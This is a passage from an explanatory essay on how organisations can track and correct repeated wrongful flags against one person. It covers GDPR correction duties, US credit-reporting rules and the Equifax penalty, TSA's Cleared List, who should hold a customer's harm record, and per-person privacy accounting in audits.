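To change the rule for her, the company could stop treating a transfer as suspicious when it goes to the same relatives, in roughly the usual amount, just after payday. It should not exempt her from fraud checks altogether. Because a software update can easily undo the fix, the company should then run her past transfers through every new version before release. HMRC has promised something similar for families it has cleared, but has not explained how it will work.

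Data-protection law in the EU and UK addresses repeated errors. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must inform each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who the recipients were. Little published evidence exists on how often organisations comply. A person who never learns that they were wrongly flagged can't check whether the recipients were told of the correction.

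A later data update can undo a correction, as happened in a Belgian case. A phone customer asked Proximus, which published telephone directories, to leave out his details, and it did. His phone company later sent Proximus a routine update that did not mark the details as private, and software published them again. In October 2022 the EU's highest court held that Proximus had to tell the phone company that supplied the data, and the other directory publishers that received them, that he no longer agreed to publication. If the phone company were not told, its next update could restore the details again.

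US credit-reporting law has more detailed rules for errors that reappear. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a disputed item and must delete it if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it. The bureau may restore the item only if the lender or other company that supplied it certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the consumer in writing within five business days. The bureau must also have reasonable procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing.

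The law is weaker on copies already sent. The bureau must notify earlier recipients of a report only if the consumer asks and names them, and only if they received it within the past six months, or two years if it was for employment. If a landlord turned someone down seven months ago because of a false debt, that person has no right under this provision to have the bureau notify the landlord.

Even a duty to keep errors from returning has not reliably prevented repeats. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, to pay $15 million, partly because it had let deleted errors back into people's reports. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax fined $15 million over its handling of consumer disputes* reports that Equifax had no way to identify and block information linked to identity theft, so people had to dispute the same errors repeatedly. This is strong evidence of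 a fault at a company that, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), collects data about most American adults, but it doesn't show what share of deleted errors came back.

Part of the problem is that the supplier of a false item is also the one asked to confirm it. In WTOP's *Equifax Ordered to Pay $15 Million. Here's What Consumers Should Know* (2025), a critic complains that credit bureaus "parrot" whatever the supplier tells them. If the payments company ran its fraud register this way, it would check the nurse's complaint using the same software that had flagged her. A better rule would require new evidence before anyone could restore a deleted flag.

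Enforcement is also uncertain. The CFPB has accused Experian, another of the three, of similar failures, and the case was still open after a court ruling in January 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. But the agency has dismissed six other credit-reporting cases, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), and its *Semi-Annual Report, Spring 2025* (2025) describes its remaining examinations as "significantly scaled down".

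### When the record becomes a mark

A harm record is meant to protect the customer, but someone in a hurry may mistake it for a list of suspects. This reportedly happened with the Cleared List, which named people who had already proved their innocence. TSA officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that one airline had tied the list to the same computer code as the watchlists, so everyone on it had to report to a ticket counter, whether or not they matched a watchlist. The airline said it lacked the programming resources to fix this.

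A payments company could make the same mistake less visibly. A model trained on all the company's data might recommend closing the accounts of customers with long harm records because they take up more staff time. A loan officer who sees three fraud alerts might not read far enough to see their outcomes.

The company can reduce these risks by storing the records separately and limiting what it shares with other systems. The fraud software should receive only a yes or no on whether the customer has reached the review trigger. Analysts handling a case can see the entries, but the sales and lending departments have no access to the records. The list of losses needs particular care because it may include a missed rent payment or an illness. For most purposes, a range such as "under $100" is enough without the details of the loss.

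Deleting old entries also protects people, but it can hurt those who later seek compensation, like the Dutch parents reconstructing their losses from the childcare benefits scandal. The payments company could send the nurse a copy of each entry before deleting it.

### Who should hold it

Where the record is kept determines who can act on it and who can abuse it.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main drawback |
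|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Can check it before the next stop | May leave out its own mistakes or use the record against the customer |
| An ombudsman | Independent, and can compare organisations | Holds a sensitive file on many people and is too slow to prevent a stop |
| The person | Decides who sees it and can take it to another bank | Has to look after it, and a lender may insist on seeing it |
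| Nobody, because auditors count errors and then delete the data | Leaves no lasting file | Cannot help the people whose errors it counts |

Only the organisation can use the record in the seconds between a flag and a stop. But it has a reason to keep a poor record, since a careful list of wrongful stops would help a customer who sued. An ombudsman doesn't have this conflict of interest. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service already has files on disputes with many firms, though only for people who complained. For its records to be complete, every firm would have to report every stop to it, and a single leak could then expose many people.

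A record held by the nurse herself could help when she changes banks, provided each company signed its entries digitally so nobody could forge them. But she might not really be free to keep it private. A landlord could ask every applicant for a copy, and those who refused might look as if they had something to hide. The redress number avoids much of this problem because the traveller carries only a number and the government keeps the details.

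The most workable arrangement is probably for the payments company to keep a short-lived record, give customers a copy, and let outside auditors examine the records of a sample of customers each year. The auditors would check whether the entries were accurate and whether anyone had used them for another purpose.

### A limit on what audits reveal about each person

Repeated audits reduce privacy even if the auditors publish only totals. If a company publishes the number of wrongful stops among all its customers and then the number among customers outside the nurse's village, a neighbour can subtract to find the number in the village.

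Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting what a published result reveals about any one person. It requires that the result be almost equally likely whether or not that person's data went into it, and analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise. The privacy loss measures how much the result can still depend on that person's data.

Losses add up over many analyses. The usual method charges everyone for the worst case, meaning the person whose data could affect each result most. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, instead keep a running total for each person. If ρₜ(i) is the loss to person i from analysis t, and B is the privacy budget, the analysis includes that person only if:

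ρ₁(i) + ρ₂(i) + … + ρₜ(i) ≤ B

The method leaves out any person whose privacy loss would otherwise exceed the limit B and continues with everyone else. Feldman and Zrnic prove that this keeps the overall privacy loss within B, even if analysts choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. *S-BDT* (2023) uses the method to train decision trees, a common type of prediction model, so that training can continue on the data of people who still have some privacy budget left.

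For a published total with random noise of typical size σ, the loss is:

ρ(i) = α × q(i)² ÷ 2σ²

Here q(i) is the amount person i adds to the total, and α sets how strictly the standard treats rare but revealing results. Suppose auditors publish the total number of wrongful stops, with α at 2 and σ at 10. A customer with one stop has a loss of 0.01, and the nurse, with twelve, has a loss of 1.44. If the budget is 2, the customer can be included in 200 such totals but the nurse in only one.

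In an audit of repeated errors, this method drops the worst-hit people first, so later totals would make the errors look less concentrated than they are. The auditors could measure concentration first, while everyone still has a full privacy budget, or add more noise. They should also keep each person's running privacy loss secret. As Feldman and Zrnic point out, that loss depends on the person's data, so anyone who learned that the nurse had used up her budget could guess that she had been stopped many times.

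Harm is much harder to total than privacy loss, so it is harder to stop acting against a person once the total reaches a limit. An analyst can calculate the privacy loss before running an analysis, and all losses are in the same unit. The payments company learned of the nurse's $25 late fee only after the stop, and only because someone phoned her. Stopping at a limit is also riskier, because leaving a person out of fraud checks would expose her account to thieves, while leaving her out of a statistic does little harm.

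### Tracking harm across organisations

To follow one person through several organisations, those organisations would need a shared database, a reliable way to recognise the same person, an agreed definition of a wrongful action, and legal permission to exchange the data. Somebody would also have to be responsible for correcting the combined record and paying for it.

In 2009 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that TSA and the border agency, both part of DHS, did not tell each other when they had misidentified a traveller, so someone cleared by one could still have trouble with the other. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee later recommended that Congress require DHS to track all extra screening by both agencies, including its effects on particular people.

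Security agencies have a reason to resist giving people such a record. GAO explains that the US government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, because a real suspect who found out could destroy evidence or change plans. Banks face a similar limit because they could not mention a suspicious activity report in a customer's copy of the record. Without those entries, the record would be least complete for the people who most need to know why they keep being stopped.

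Privacy campaigners are likely to object too. Civil-liberties groups brought the case against SyRI, the Dutch system that linked government files to find welfare fraud. A database of everyone's suspensions, refusals and bans would link similar files, and a later government could use it to look for fraudsters. Companies would object to the cost and to handing evidence to people who might sue them.

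A more modest scheme would share corrections without sharing histories. When the payments company withdrew the nurse's flag, the fraud register would notify every bank that had read the entry, and each bank would confirm that it had removed its copy. No bank would learn how often the others had stopped her. Researchers could study the total harm separately by recruiting a few thousand volunteers, collecting their records from several organisations, and deleting the links between those records when the study ended.
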